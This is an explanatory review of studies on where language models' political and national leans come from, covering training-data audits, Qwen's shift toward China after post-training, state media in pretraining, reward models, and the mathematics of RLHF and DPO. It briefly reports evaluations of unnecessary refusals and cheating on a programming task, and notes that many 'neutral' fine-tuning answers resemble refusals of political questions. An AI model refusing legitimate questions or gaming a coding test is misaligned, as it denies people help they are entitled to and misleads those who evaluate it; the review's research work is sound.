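The inheritance account requires the pretraining text to lean politically, which anyone with the data can check. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) checks this for models with public training data. The first version covered OLMo 2. A revised version covers its successor, Olmo 3, and two older models, Falcon 2 and Pythia. The pretraining datasets of these three models do not overlap.

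For the revised version, the researchers drew random samples of 500,000 documents from Olmo 3's main pretraining set and 200,000 from most of the other datasets, leaving out code and mathematics. They used the whole DPO set because it has only about 255,000 documents. After they removed non-English text, two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. "Neutral" covered both text without political content and political text that took no evident side.

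| Training data | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3) | Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (Olmo 3) | Midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 example answers | SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
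| Olmo 3 preference pairs | DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones at every stage of training, as they must if models inherit their lean from pretraining data. But the imbalance is much greater in the post-training data, where politics is rarer. The classifier found only 523 right-leaning answers among roughly 145,000 examples. The same figures could therefore also support the view that post-training creates the lean.

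The classifier can label a document left-leaning even if it isn't about party politics. Its instructions list "estate tax" as a left-leaning term and "death tax" as a right-leaning one, although "estate tax" is the tax's legal name. In the OLMo 2 version of the study, one group of preference data concerned respectful dialogue, with 250 left-leaning documents and five right-leaning ones. Another consisted of stories about people from diverse backgrounds, with 262 left-leaning and 19 right-leaning. Assistants produce a lot of text that urges courtesy and inclusion, which may explain part of the imbalance in post-training data. The pretraining text had more open argument from both sides. Its documents on gun control leaned right by 234 to 98, while those on climate and energy leaned left by 1,300 to 219.

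The classifier also makes mistakes. In a set of news articles that people had already labelled, it found 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, which suggests the real surplus of left-leaning text could be larger than measured. It did better on 145 political documents, most or all of them from the training data itself, finding 89% of the right-leaning ones and 81% of the left-leaning ones. These tests provide little evidence about how often it labels neutral web pages as political. More than nine in ten sampled documents are neutral, so even a low rate of such errors could account for a substantial share of the documents with a political label. An error in the other direction came from the earlier version's classifier, which labelled as neutral a press release in which a Republican senator blamed Democratic policies for inflation.

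To check the classifier's result, Ceron and colleagues counted pages from news outlets with a known slant. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.09% of Dolma 3 and right-leaning outlets 0.20%. This agrees with the classifier, but 74 of the 94 popular US outlets on the list leaned left, so the count was likely to find more left-leaning pages anyway.

### What a correlation over eight issues can show

A left lean in training text does not prove that the text makes a model lean left. To connect the two, Ceron and colleagues measured the stances of models and their training data on the same eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection.

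The models responded to 239 statements from voting advice applications (websites that match voters with parties) in seven European countries. Each statement came in six wordings with 12 instructions, and each model answered every combination 30 times, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. The resulting stance score ranges from −1 for consistent opposition to a policy to 1 for consistent support.

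Another language model judged whether each political document in the training data supported or opposed each policy. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the data's stance is (S − O)/(S + O). In OLMo 2's main pretraining data, about 3% of the political documents supported a restrictive migration policy and 7% opposed it, which gives a stance of about −0.4. In its supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data, the shares were about 1% and 6%, for a stance of about −0.7.

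The two sets of stances matched closely. The correlation coefficient r measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, with 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none. Across 13 pairings of an OLMo 2 model with a dataset, r averaged 0.90. In the revised study, the average was 0.88. The Olmo 3 base model already reached 0.92 with its main pretraining data, and the model after SFT reached 0.96 with the SFT data. Pythia's 0.66 was not statistically distinguishable from zero, which Ceron and colleagues attributed to the model's many invalid answers.

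A correlation over eight issues has only eight data points, so it is imprecise even when it is high. Falcon 2's value of 0.88 has a confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. The choice of issues also makes a high value likely. Four are policies the left tends to support, such as a larger welfare state, and most of the others are policies the right tends to support, such as restricting migration. Any left-leaning dataset and any left-leaning model will both score high on the first group and low on the second, so their scores will correlate strongly even if the model's lean has a different cause.

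The correlations also cannot show which dataset mattered, because the four pretraining datasets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. After SFT, OLMo 2 correlated at 0.94 with its SFT data and at 0.84 with its main pretraining data, a small difference given only eight data points. Ceron and colleagues describe their results as associations, not proof of cause.

Their comparison of training stages is more informative. The Olmo 3 base model leaned the same way as the finished assistant on all eight issues, though its lean was usually weaker and was not statistically significant on two of them. This is hard to explain if post-training alone creates the lean. But the Olmo base model had already been trained on some assistant-style answers during midtraining. Pythia had no such midtraining, and it leaned slightly toward restricting migration even though its pretraining data had the largest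 surplus of left-leaning documents of the four pretraining sets.

### Seven models before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent tested whether language models lean toward particular countries, rather than parties. They used the base and chat versions of seven small open models, three from Western companies (Mistral, Meta and Google) and four from Chinese ones (Alibaba, Baichuan, Zhipu and 01.AI). They wrote 79 short descriptions of disputes between two countries, filled in the names of eight countries (28 possible pairs), and gave them to each model. In one dispute, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and that country shoots it down. One government says the pilot strayed by mistake, and the other says the intrusion was deliberate.

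A model might favour whichever country comes first, or whichever defends itself, without having a national lean. The researchers therefore used versions of the scenarios with the aggressor first and with the defender first, and also swapped the countries' names. They asked both which country had acted more justifiably and which had acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should answer China to the first question and the other country to the second. The main results use the 31 scenarios in which answers usually reversed between the two questions.

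The researchers read the probabilities the model assigned to "A" and "B" as its next token and computed the log-odds, the natural logarithm of one probability divided by the other. Zero means no preference between the countries, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1.

| Model (maker) | Base version | Chat version | Change toward China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
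| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

Bladon and Bent describe Qwen's pretraining data as mainly Chinese, but its base version was close to neutral. Its chat version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. The three Western models all moved away from China, by between 0.72 and 2.04. Six of the seven models, all but Yi, moved toward what the paper counts as their maker's side.

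Qwen's lean was as strong in disputes over airspace and trade as in those over sovereignty and nuclear programmes. It was much stronger against the United States (+4.34) and Japan (+4.39) than against Indonesia (+0.78), so part of the lean may be directed against Western-aligned countries. It also appeared with invented countries, which have no history for a model to learn. Qwen favoured "Zhaodong", which sounds Chinese, and disfavoured "Bretherland", which sounds English.

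The evidence for a general rule about makers is weaker. If each model were equally likely to shift either way, at least six of seven would shift in the same direction 12.5% of the time, which gives the paper's p-value of 0.125. A test that also uses the size of each shift gives a p-value of 0.032, but with only seven models, a different result for one model could change either finding.

The shifts counted as "toward the maker" also differ from one another. GLM's base version leaned against China, and post-training brought it almost to neutral. Bladon and Bent suspect that this base version had already been trained on instruction data, so they leave it out when they describe base models as neutral, but they still count its shift among the six. For the Western models, a shift counts as toward the maker if it is against China. Mistral, the French company's model, disfavoured France when prompted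 in English, scoring −1.46.

Another weakness is that the test works only if the model is likely to answer with a letter. In English, Mistral's base version gave "A" and "B" a combined probability of 0.04%, and its chat version gave them 9%. Mistral's scores therefore describe answers it would rarely give. Qwen doesn't have this problem, because both its versions gave the two letters a combined probability of about 99% or more.

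A base model may have a lean that this kind of question does not bring out, even if it readily picks a letter. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), hints in the prompt changed the answers of four out of five base models only 0.2% to 4% as often as those of their post-trained counterparts. If post-training makes models respond more strongly to prompt content, it could also make them respond more strongly to a country's name. A base model's weak reaction to the name would then not prove that it has no associations with that country.

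Qwen's base model was the exception in that study. Its developers had used earlier Qwen assistants to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, so it was not purely pretrained. The base model still showed no pro-China lean in Bladon and Bent's test, which makes the change after post-training more striking.

The size of Qwen's lean depends on the answer format. When the chat version had to write one or two sentences of reasoning before choosing, its score fell from +2.91 to +0.84. The study cannot show which part of post-training caused the shift toward China, or whether Alibaba intended it. It could be a side effect of example answers written for another purpose.

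### The language of the prompt

The language of a question can change how favourably a model treats a country, without any change to the model's weights. Bladon and Bent translated their scenarios into French and Chinese. Mistral, whose maker is French, went from disfavouring France to favouring it when tested in French, with its score for France rising from −1.46 to +0.45. All four Chinese models became less favourable to China in French, and Qwen's score fell by 2.02.

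Presenting the scenarios in Chinese had mixed effects. Five of the seven chat models became more favourable to China, by between 0.25 and 2.64, but Baichuan and Qwen became less favourable. Base models also shifted toward China, and the difference between base and chat models was not statistically significant (p = 0.66). Mistral shifted the most, but it was about six times as likely to answer with a letter in Chinese as in English, so its two scores are hard to compare. Claude translated the scenarios, and its choice of words may have affected the results.

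*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) found a larger effect of prompting in Chinese among models that process both images and text. The models framed an issue in line with the Chinese state's position in 16.0% of answers to Chinese prompts and 5.9% of answers to English ones. The rate was higher in Chinese for every model, including those from outside China. The two studies' results may differ because they covered different subjects. Bladon and Bent's symmetrical disputes leave out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, where they expect the preferences of Chinese models to be strongest.

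These effects may arise because a model draws more heavily on training text in the language of the question. To test this, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, gave Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model with little Chinese in its training data, additional pretraining on Chinese documents. They trained one version on news articles that the Chinese government had scripted, another on other state-controlled news with similar topics and dates, and a third on a random sample of Chinese web text. Each version then went through standard post-training in English.

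All three sets made the model's answers in Chinese more favourable to China's government, and the scripted news had the largest effect. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on scripted news denied it and cited the country's "people's democracy".

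The experiment is stronger evidence for inheritance than a correlation, because the researchers controlled which text each model received. It also shows that a national lean from pretraining can survive later training, contrary to a strict reading of Bladon and Bent's title. It does not show how large the effect is in commercial models. Articles concentrated near the end of pretraining may influence a model more than the same articles scattered among trillions of tokens. The post-training was also in English, so it may have done little to change answers in Chinese.

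Waight and colleagues found long passages from state-coordinated media in 3.1 million Chinese documents in a widely used open training dataset, or 1.64% of its Chinese portion. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the matches.

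Commercial models show a pattern consistent with this mechanism. Nine human raters compared pairs of answers to the same questions about China and judged the Chinese answer more favourable than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons. Waight and colleagues also looked at 37 countries whose language is spoken mostly within that country, and found that models' answers in that language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free. The experiment with Llama is important because neither comparison rules out other differences between languages.

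### Ratings and the truth

Researchers can examine a reward model's preferences directly, without generating any conversation. Fulay and colleagues, among the first to test reward models for a political lean, used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of statements on the same topic, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. They had three publicly available reward models score each statement. All three scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The larger models leaned further left, but the models also differed in their training data.

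These reward models had learned from human preferences, which might include raters' political views. Fulay and colleagues therefore trained new ones to prefer true statements to false ones, using four datasets, one each of scientific facts, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and simple everyday facts. They started from base Pythia models in three sizes, which gave 12 combinations of dataset and size. The left-leaning statements received higher average scores in 11 of them, and the gap usually grew with model size.

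The lean varied by topic. Both groups of reward models scored left-leaning statements higher on immigration and right-leaning statements higher on taxation. The models trained on truthfulness also scored right-leaning statements higher on the death penalty, although several chat models produce arguments for the left's position on that topic.

Political content in the truthfulness datasets is an unlikely cause of the political lean. Fulay and colleagues found that it made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and they removed what they found before training.

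Factual disagreement between the parties may explain some of the lean. If right-leaning statements more often depend on false claims, a model that has learned to reward truth should score left-leaning statements higher. Climate change would be an obvious example, and the ordinary reward models did favour the left most strongly there. The results from the truthfulness models fit this explanation less well. These models favoured the left by about 0.07 points on climate change, compared with 0.10 on immigration and 0.23 on labour unions, where much of the dispute concerns interests and values.

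The lean could also come from style. For example, false statements and right-leaning ones might both contain more negative words. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained a simple program that used only sequences of up to three words. If wording alone caused the lean, the program should have shown the same lean as the larger models. It did for the everyday facts but not for the other three datasets.

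The style of the test statements is harder to rule out as an explanation. In one pair, the left-leaning statement calls for equal rights for LGBTQ+ people, while the right-leaning one describes those rights as undermining traditional values. A reward model might prefer the first because it sounds more agreeable. GPT-3.5 may also have written one side's statements more clearly than the other's. On average, another model gave the left-leaning statements an 81% probability of being liberal, but gave the right-leaning ones only a 65% probability of being conservative.

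The lean may also come from pretraining. Every reward model in the truthfulness experiment began as a Pythia base model, and Pythia was trained on the Pile, in which Ceron and colleagues counted 2.55 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. If factual writing and left-leaning writing often appear in similar places, a model could learn to associate them, and that association could affect its judgments of truth. This would be consistent with the stronger lean of larger models, which can learn more such associations. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) also suggests that such biases can come from pretraining. Fulay and colleagues did not determine the cause.

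A later study, *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), complicates the idea that reward models lean left at all. It compared seven reward models with 60 groups of Americans who had answered opinion surveys. It converted each model's scores for the possible answers to a question into percentages, as if they were a population's responses. On average, the models came closest to people in the South with less formal education. They matched people with strong political views on either side comparatively poorly.

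Elle's seven reward models included UltraRM and three from OpenAssistant. UltraRM and one OpenAssistant model were also among the three ordinary reward models that Fulay and colleagues found to lean left. Both findings can be true because Fulay and colleagues compared partisan statements, while Elle compared whole distributions of survey answers. A reward model that scores all the options similarly could resemble a group with divided opinions and still slightly prefer the left's statement in most pairs.

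If training for truth does produce a left lean, developers could correct the reward model until the two sides' statements score equally, but this would reward falsehood where one side's statement depends on a false claim. They could also leave the lean alone, but it would then extend to questions that facts cannot settle, such as union rights. A better approach would be to separate factual claims from value judgments before scoring them, although many political statements contain both. Fulay and colleagues did not use their reward models to train an assistant, so the effect on an assistant's answers remains unknown.

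*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) goes further and argues that a left lean is inevitable in aligned models. The results on taxation and the right-leaning policy choices of Grok 4.3 do not fit a uniform left lean. They suggest that current training commonly produces a left lean but does not have to.

### How far the two accounts are compatible

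A model can acquire associations from its pretraining text, and post-training can strengthen some of them, weaken others and add new ones. Adding Chinese state news to Llama's pretraining changed the finished model's answers, so post-training doesn't create every lean. Nor do models simply inherit their leans from pretraining, since Qwen's base and chat versions differed greatly on the same test.

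Much of the remaining disagreement is about how to interpret weak answers from base models. Ceron and colleagues found weak stances in the same direction as the assistant's and concluded that the lean was there before post-training. Bladon and Bent found scores near zero and concluded that the lean was mostly absent at that stage. A base model that is bad at answering questions could produce either result, whatever associations it has learned. The two studies also measured different things, and a mild left lean on European policy issues could come mainly from web text even if a preference for China in military disputes comes mainly from Alibaba's post-training.

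Researchers could separate the two causes by training different base models on the same example answers, and the same base model on different ones. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) did this for cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment. Models that shared a base had more similar biases than models that shared example answers, so pretraining was the main source of those biases. That result may not carry over to politics, because Bhatia and colleagues found that different sets of example answers gave models different stances on immigration. Their finding suggests that SFT considerably influences the positions a model states.

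The evidence best supports a mixed explanation for the common left lean, in which pretraining text gives many models a mild tilt and example answers that lean further left make it stronger and more consistent. It is less certain how much ratings contribute, because reward models lean left on some tests but not on others. National leans vary more between developers, and Qwen's changed too much during post-training to be just a continuation of the base model's lean.

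## Why later training stages only partly move an earlier lean

Preference training often leaves in place much of the lean that a model has already acquired from its pretraining text and example answers. The mathematics of the training objective partly explains this, but the usual preference data probably explain more.

### The objective and its solution

In RLHF, the developer trains the model to make this quantity as large as possible:

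average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

- x is a prompt, and y is an answer to it.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training answers x with y.
- π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the reference model, usually the model as it was after SFT.
- r(x, y) is the reward, the score that the reward model gives the answer.
- KL(π ‖ π_ref), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over answers that the model in training writes. It is zero if both models give every answer the same probability.
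- β is a positive number that the developer chooses. It sets how much reward a given divergence costs.

The problem has an exact solution:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π\* is the best possible model under the objective, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers to x add up to 1. Each answer's new probability is therefore proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β). Lambert explains in a 2026 lecture, *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, that a large β barely changes the reference model's probabilities, while a small β concentrates them on the highest-scoring answers. An answer that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

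DPO aims for the same solution. Rearranging the formula shows that an answer's reward equals β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels out when comparing two answers to the same prompt, so DPO needs no separate reward model. It still needs the reference model and β, and its solution depends on the reference model's probabilities in the same way.

### A worked example

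Suppose the reference model gives a left-leaning answer to a question about immigration 60% of the time, a balanced one 30% and a right-leaning one 10%. The developer gives balanced answers some extra reward and rewards left-leaning and right-leaning answers equally.

| | Left | Balanced | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 6 to 1 |
| Extra reward of β for balance | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 6 to 1 |
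| Extra reward of 3β for balance | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 6 to 1 |

An extra reward of β multiplies the balanced share by e, about 2.72, raising it from 0.30 to 0.82. The three shares then add up to 1.52, and dividing each by 1.52 gives the second row, apart from rounding.

With the larger reward, nine in ten answers are balanced, so a test that counts balanced answers would show a large improvement. But when the model does take a side, it still leans left six times out of seven. To make left- and right-leaning answers equally likely, the developer would have to reward right-leaning answers more than left-leaning ones by β ln 6, or about 1.79β. A company that wants neutral answers has little reason to do that, because it would mean preferring one kind of slanted answer to another.

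The same reasoning applies within the balanced category. If the reference model's balanced answers usually open with the left's arguments, and the reward doesn't depend on the order, the trained model's balanced answers usually will too. A lean in order or emphasis can therefore survive training that successfully increases the reward.

The example assumes that training reaches the exact optimum and that the reward depends only on the category. Real training adjusts billions of shared weights and stops after a limited number of steps, and reward models score individual texts, not whole categories. If the left-leaning answers were more courteous and the reward model gave courteous answers higher scores, the ratio would rise above 6 to 1. It would fall below that if the right-leaning answers were more courteous.

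The formula also doesn't determine how the model answers prompts left out of training, because those prompts contribute neither reward nor penalty. This differs from the case where the reward model scores all answers to a training prompt equally, which leaves the reference model's probabilities for that prompt unchanged. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, training on questions about immigration will probably change its answers to similar questions. Only testing can show whether it also changes how the model writes a short story about a border guard.

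### Accurate ratings and a biased result

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that a reference model's lean can survive even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. When there are two possible answers and β is 1, the trained model's odds of giving one answer rather than the other equal the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds.

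In the immigration example, if raters are evenly divided between the left-leaning and the right-leaning answer, their odds are 1 to 1, so the model's odds stay at 6 to 1 in favor of the left-leaning answer. If 60% of raters preferred the right-leaning answer, the model's odds would be 6 × 40/60, or 4 to 1. The model would still choose the left-leaning answer in 80% of the cases where it chose one of the two, although most raters preferred the right-leaning one.

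In the extreme case, the reference model gives one answer almost all the probability, and the raters' preferences hardly matter. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. They drew pairs of answers from two small models, Llama 2 7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the reference model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were much less lopsided. This need not reflect strong opinions in the models. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long answer is usually far less likely than a short one, whatever view it expresses. Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in length explain much of the effect.

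Swapping the KL divergence for another measure of the same family does not help. Xiao and colleagues instead replaced the penalty with a term that rewards varied answers, so that the optimum matches the reward model's preferences. The first version made OPT-1.3B write unnatural text. The text's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable it is, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. A second version used the reference model to identify natural-sounding answers and matched preferences mainly among those. It reduced the mismatch with the reward model by 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT.

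The reference model has a lean, but it is also useful because it keeps the answers readable. The experiments did not measure politics. A model that matched its raters exactly would reproduce their political views, which might be no more balanced than the reference model's.

### The reward model's own starting point

In the worked example, the reward treats the left and the right alike, but real reward models may not. Fulay and colleagues found several that scored left-leaning statements higher. Such a preference could come from the language model that the developer uses to build the reward model.

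*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* examines ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. The researchers used 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and recorded how each model scored many one-word answers. They grouped the words with a psychological dictionary, in which "agency" covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "skills", and "communion" covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends". The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did and communion words lower. On prompts about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. Before any preference training, the pretrained Llama and Gemma models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words.

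To see whether training would remove the difference, the researchers built new reward models on small versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training, levelled off about a third of the way through and never closed. In further runs with different amounts of data, mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons. The same amount did not close the gap between a reward model built on Qwen and either of the other two. Another group's reward models still showed a large difference between Llama and Gemma after more than 630,000 comparisons. However, that group's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to write text, and may therefore preserve its values too.

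These results show that identical preference data can produce reward models with different values. They do not show that a base model makes a reward model lean left or right, because agency and communion are not party positions. The researchers also tested words for five moral concerns. Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Psychologists usually associate care and fairness with liberals and say conservatives give more weight to the other three than liberals do, so neither model family fits one side. The method also covers only very short answers.

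If a base model also passed on a political preference, that preference could considerably affect the assistant. If the reward model in the worked example scored left-leaning answers above right-leaning ones by half of β, the left-to-right ratio would rise from 6:1 to about 10:1. The reference model and the reward model may also come from the same base model, in which case a lean in one could reinforce a similar lean in the other.

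### Stances before and after each stage

Bhatia and colleagues tested saved versions of models throughout post-training. They began with four base models, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion weights and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. Their test has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics that include immigration, abortion and the death penalty. The questions come from a collection of prompts that people in 75 countries wrote.

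Each version of a model answered every question five times. GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic, and the researchers averaged these probabilities. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded 25,000 answers and gave the same label as GPT-4o for 93%.

SFT changed the models' stances early. When the researchers trained the smaller Llama on WildChat, the neutral share of its answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, and that share was already close to its peak after 9% of the training. Training on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15. These changes resembled the datasets. Among examples related to the test questions, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

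In a sample of 500 neutral examples from WildChat, 62% resembled refusals and 38% discussed the topic in a balanced way. The researchers attribute this to GPT-3.5, which wrote the answers. A model trained on these answers may therefore look politically neutral mainly because it avoids political questions.

SFT can change stances so readily because its objective has no reference model. At the optimum, the model gives each kind of answer as often as it appears in the examples. If the examples for the immigration question were 10% left-leaning, 80% balanced and 10% right-leaning, a perfectly fitted model would answer in those same proportions. The original ratio of 6 to 1 would disappear without any reward for right-leaning answers. In practice, a dataset contains few political examples and training is short, so the base model's lean can still influence the result.

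Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference training using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, as well as DPO and SimPO, which is related to DPO but has no reference model. They trained on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two widely used preference datasets. They conclude that this training caused "minimal to no value drift", and their graphs of answers about abortion stay fairly flat.

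Their UltraFeedback figures, which cover abortion, immigration and climate change, show somewhat more movement than that phrase suggests. Most changes were 0.20 or smaller, but under SimPO the supportive share on climate action rose by 0.27. The neutral share fell by between 0.05 and 0.24 on all three topics under all three algorithms, so the model became somewhat more opinionated. PPO and SimPO moved it mainly toward support, which is usually the left's position on these topics, while DPO moved it mainly toward opposition on immigration and climate action.

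These modest changes fit the small difference in stance between the preferred and rejected answers in both datasets. In the formula, exp(r/β) is then about the same for left-leaning and right-leaning answers, so the ratio of their probabilities stays close to its value after SFT.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) reports a related pattern in much larger commercial models. The company's interpretability team applied only the SFT stage to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the finished products, which had also gone through the later stages. The SFT-only and finished models scored about the same on tests of ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, unnecessary refusals and cheating on a programming task. They also behaved similarly on 50,000 real user prompts.

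The team did not test political answers, and it warns that the finding may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini. One reader of Google DeepMind's post suggested that the company's later safety training might be weak, in which case the result would reflect one company's training rather than a limit of reinforcement learning. Another asked how much of the behaviour came from pretraining, which the comparison cannot show because it includes no scores for the base models.

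Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, reports that removing the SFT examples that seem to cause an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. The traits it studied, such as expressions of negative emotion, were not political, but the finding is a reason not to assume that deleting the most obviously partisan answers would remove a political lean set by SFT.

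### Preference data with political contrast

Bhatia and colleagues tested whether the algorithms or the data caused the small changes by building a preference dataset with strong contrast. They selected 9,453 prompts on their 11 topics from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then wrote two answers to each prompt, one supporting the position in question and one opposing it. The researchers labelled the supportive answer as preferred throughout one version of the dataset and as rejected throughout the other.

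With these data, DPO greatly changed the models' stances. The table shows the results for the smaller Llama after SFT on WildChat. Each figure is the change in the share of answers that took the side favoured in training.

| Topic | Training favoured support | Training favoured opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| Death penalty | +0.30 | +0.81 |
| Progressive economic and social policy | +0.77 | +0.63 |
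| Climate action | +0.44 | +0.57 |
| Immigration | +0.53 | +0.46 |

On abortion, a model whose answers had been almost entirely neutral came to support or oppose it in at least 84% or 90% of its answers, depending on the data, so a stance acquired in SFT is not permanent. The new stances also carried over to other questions on the same topics, since the test questions came from a different collection than the training prompts.

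The paper describes these results inconsistently in two places. For immigration, the main text reports 0.46 as the change in supportive answers when training favoured opposition, but the appendix lists 0.46 as the rise in opposing answers and shows supportive answers falling by 0.06. The main text also concludes that DPO moves a model "only partway" toward a stance that was rare after SFT. This does not hold as a general rule, since opposition rose by 0.90 for abortion and 0.81 for the death penalty.

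Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO does more to strengthen a stance the model already favours than to introduce a new one. The evidence differs between models. In Qwen 3 4B after SFT on WildChat, the change toward support was larger than the change toward opposition on nine of the 11 topics. In the smaller Llama, the change toward opposition was larger on six. A stance's share has less room to rise when it is already high, so comparing the two changes does not test the argument cleanly.

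The second inconsistency concerns β. In the main text, Bhatia and colleagues write that smaller values of β in DPO keep the model closer to the reference model, and they cite an experiment in support. The DPO objective implies the opposite, as does their own discussion of PPO, where a larger β limits the change. In a short run, a small β could also limit the change, because β scales the training signal at the start. At the optimum, however, a larger β always keeps the model closer to the reference model.

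DPO has a large effect on these data because one side's answer wins every comparison. The DPO objective therefore keeps improving as the model makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. No finite gap between the two is optimal, so the model keeps moving until training ends. If raters disagreed and each side's answer won some of the comparisons, the best gap would be finite.

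These results are good evidence that preference training can change a stated position if the data consistently reward the change. They are weaker evidence about training for neutrality, because every preferred answer in the dataset takes a side, whereas a company would reward balanced answers over slanted ones. Training that directly targets unequal treatment, such as that of Phan and colleagues, also changes models' scores, although it has drawbacks and limits.

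### Resistance without a KL penalty

PPO had much less effect than DPO on the same synthetic data. When training favoured opposition to immigration, the share of the WildChat-trained Llama's answers opposing it rose by only 0.08, and when training favoured support, the supportive share did not change. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small effect mainly to the KL penalty and report that stances moved more when they reduced it.

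The formula suggests that the penalty was not the only cause. The main PPO runs used a β of only 0.05, so a reward advantage of 0.25 for opposing answers would multiply their odds relative to supportive ones by about 150 at the exact optimum. Since the model moved so little, either the reward model scored the two sides almost equally or training ended far from the optimum.

PPO had larger effects elsewhere in the same study. In models that had already gone through SFT on Alpaca, it raised opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54 and opposition to climate action by 0.42. But the paper reports identical changes for Llama and Qwen on every topic, which is almost certainly an error, so it's unclear which model the numbers describe.

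SimPO has no reference model, so it provides clearer evidence of resistance that does not depend on the penalty. SimPO raised the opposing share of the WildChat-trained Llama's answers by at most 0.04 on any topic when training favoured opposition, but raised the supportive share by as much as 0.43 when training favoured support. Bhatia and colleagues attribute SimPO's smaller changes to its target margin, which weakens the training signal once the preferred answer is sufficiently more likely than the rejected one.

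Another likely reason is the learning rate, which determines how much each training step changes the weights. The researchers followed recommended settings for each algorithm, so DPO's learning rate was 20 times as high as that of PPO or SimPO. Comparing the three therefore cannot show how much of DPO's advantage comes from its objective and how much from its larger steps.

Reinforcement learning also tends to preserve earlier behaviour because it trains on the model's own answers, known as "on-policy" data. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with SFT on new tasks that both learned about equally well, and found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. Among the many ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning tended to find solutions close to the original model, while SFT could end up arbitrarily far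 away. How far the model moved from the original, measured by KL divergence on the new task, predicted how much it forgot.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the difference to on-policy data rather than the KL penalty. In its experiments, SFT caused much less forgetting when its examples came from the model's own recent answers, regenerated for each pass through the training data. Using only answers from the original model was not enough. In the paper's simulation, the model's answers form two clusters, one of them representing earlier knowledge. Reinforcement-learning-style training reached the new target while leaving the old cluster largely intact.

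Both papers measured skills and knowledge, so applying their results to politics is an inference. A training method that preserves old behaviour in general may preserve an unwanted political lean along with valuable knowledge. A developer who wants a model to lose the lean but keep its ability to write and reason needs training that separates the two.

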